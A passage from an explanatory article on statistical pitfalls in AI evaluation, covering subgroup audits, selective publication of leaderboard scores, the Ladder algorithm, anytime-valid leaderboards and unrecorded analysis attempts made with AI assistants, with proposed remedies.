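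The other main experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and eleven were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor started without the categories' accuracies but learned to sample the less accurate categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

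Each of these categories makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, below the 5% minimum, so a single bad category doesn't count as a failure mode, although the two worst together would. A company with many small categories could pass an audit like this even if one of them was unsafe, so the minimum size should be chosen as carefully as the threshold.

The audit and the narrowing search support different conclusions. An auditor only has to show that some subgroup fails, so every bet counts towards that conclusion, whichever subgroup it is on. That is enough to refute a claim of safety everywhere, but it doesn't identify the failing subgroup. A company that narrows its claim has to show that particular categories pass, so only results from those categories count, and they don't show whether the other categories pass. The company can combine the two methods by narrowing its claim to six categories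 and then asking an independent auditor to search within them for failures.

### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

Companies can also select among versions of a model. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

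Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the published score, just as picking the best-looking layer does, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap is noise, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one.

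The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. Another note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences among 50 identical versions. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of its critics work for Cohere, which competes on it.

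The margins of error suggest a figure in between. A margin of 20 points means a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high, so the bias would be roughly 20 points, and smaller with more votes. Picking the best version also brings a real improvement if the versions differ in quality and the company releases the one it tested. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean that no single model earned all the scores.

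Later work has measured how much luck affects other leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly resampled the tasks in a benchmark and re-ranked the models each time. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The benchmark could not distinguish among the 13 models in its leading group, out of 173 in total. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

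That correction can't account for versions that nobody published. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many versions a company could have tested privately with its published lead still statistically significant. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were not significant even assuming that each company had tested only one version. The first-place model's lead of 2.61 standard errors was an exception. With a Bonferroni correction, this lead remains significant for up to 11 private versions. It remains significant for 27 only if their scores are strongly correlated, which outsiders can't check. The method excludes versions that a company developed using feedback from the benchmark, so it doesn't cover a series in which each result shapes the next attempt.

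*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against widespread gaming. It compares models' estimated abilities on benchmarks for which leading labs had published scores with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks, and finds no statistically significant sign of selective reporting or optimisation. The comparison is coarse because one published score from any of these labs was enough to put a benchmark in the first group. Readers can also rarely check individual scores. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one party.

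### The Ladder

An early remedy came from machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and a leaderboard scores them against hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team can exploit the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The team submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score above chance and takes a majority vote, as in the vote among 32 useless probes. In the paper's simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the score on an ordinary leaderboard kept improving even though the team was still guessing.

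The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations. Like the reusable holdout, it protects the data by limiting what each result reveals. Ignoring constants, its worst-case error after k submissions on n hidden answers is (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n).

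Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition and got almost the same ranking as the organisers. Teams had overfitted very little in that competition, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulation.

The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that receives separate scores for 27 private versions is much like a participant with 27 accounts.

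### Leaderboards that stay valid after every update

Some leaderboards repeat the same benchmark because a model's answers vary from run to run. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for comparing models on such a leaderboard after every run. For each ordered pair of models, the method accumulates an e-value against the hypothesis that the first is no better than the second, then applies e-Holm to all the pairs. The chance that the leaderboard ever reports a false advantage for any pair is at most 5%.

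Gao and colleagues tested ten models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking over all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. After two runs, the new method had settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. The method's guarantee covers average performance on these questions under a fixed protocol, so it doesn't extend to new questions. It also requires the runs to be independent, which Gao and colleagues say nobody can verify from the scores alone.

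*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs a confidence sequence for a single model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. An evaluator can ask one question at a time, use older models' results to choose the next one, and stop whenever the accuracy estimate is precise enough. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules.

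Both guarantees apply to a benchmark defined before anyone saw the results. If a company drops four of ten categories because the model did badly on them, the average over the other six is a new quantity that neither guarantee covers.

### AI assistants and unrecorded rounds

With an AI assistant, an analyst can try another version of an analysis in seconds. Ashton (2026) calls the result "invisible forking" in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*. The assistant may not retain or record earlier attempts, and in conversation each new attempt feels like an improvement to the same analysis.

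In Ashton's illustrative example, a software company offers randomly chosen users a discount for paying annually and wants to know whether this lowers the cost of acquiring a customer. The analyst and the assistant go through four versions:

| Analysis | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All users in the experiment | 4.2% | 0.12 |
| Only users who became paying customers | 6.8% | 0.06 |
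| The same, without users from affiliates and resellers | 8.1% | 0.02 |
| The same, over 6 months instead of 12 | 10.3% | 0.001 |

The team reports only the last of its four analyses. Two of the three changes narrow the claim to a smaller group, and all four analyses use the same data. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise the final p-value to 0.004, so the result would still be significant. But that correction covers only the analyses the team ran, not the others it might have run if the data had looked different. In the second analysis, the discount may also have affected which users became paying customers, so the two groups may no longer be comparable, and neither a correction nor fresh data would fix that.

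*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the usual formula for several independent tests to any result that looks convincing, whether or not it has a p-value. If a false claim has a 1 in k chance of looking convincing in one analysis, the chance that it does so at least once reaches 50% after about 0.69k attempts. At the 5% level, this takes 14 attempts, which an assistant can run in a few minutes. In the paper's main numerical example, k is 50 and a true claim looks convincing 90% of the time. A convincing result from a single analysis then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 45, while a convincing result that is the best of 20 analyses multiplies them by only 2.7.

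Kamitani and Shirakawa distinguish this kind of selection from leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training or analysis. Correcting for the number of attempts doesn't fix leakage. They also recommend repeating the whole search on data where the effect is absent, as a permutation test does. In the marketing example, the company could shuffle the labels showing who received the offer and let the assistant search again. An automated search is easier to repeat this way than a human analyst's judgement, provided the analyst doesn't steer it.

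### Limiting rounds and recording them

Only some of the proposed remedies restrict how many attempts people can make:

| Remedy | Proposed by | Effect on the number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At most three private versions at a time | Singh and colleagues | Limits simultaneous tests, but not the total |
| No withdrawal of scores | Singh and colleagues | Records every test |
| Scores only for clear improvements | Blum and Hardt | No limit, but each test reveals less |
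| Anytime-valid comparisons | Gao and colleagues | No limit on runs of the same comparisons |
| One main analysis, chosen in advance | Ashton | Limits the main claim to one analysis |
| Disclosure of every analysis tried | Ashton | Records the attempts |
| Disclosure of the number of attempts | Kamitani and Shirakawa | Records the attempts |
| Repeating the search where no effect exists | Kamitani and Shirakawa | No limit, but measures the false positive rate |

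A leaderboard can enforce a limit because its organisers control the scoring. An analyst working alone with an assistant has the data and the only record of what they tried, so a limit or a disclosure rule depends on the analyst's cooperation. Voluntary disclosure has worked poorly so far. Ashton cites He and Bu's study of 5.2 million papers, which found that only 0.1% of those published after 2023 disclosed AI use, although 70% of the journals had disclosure policies.
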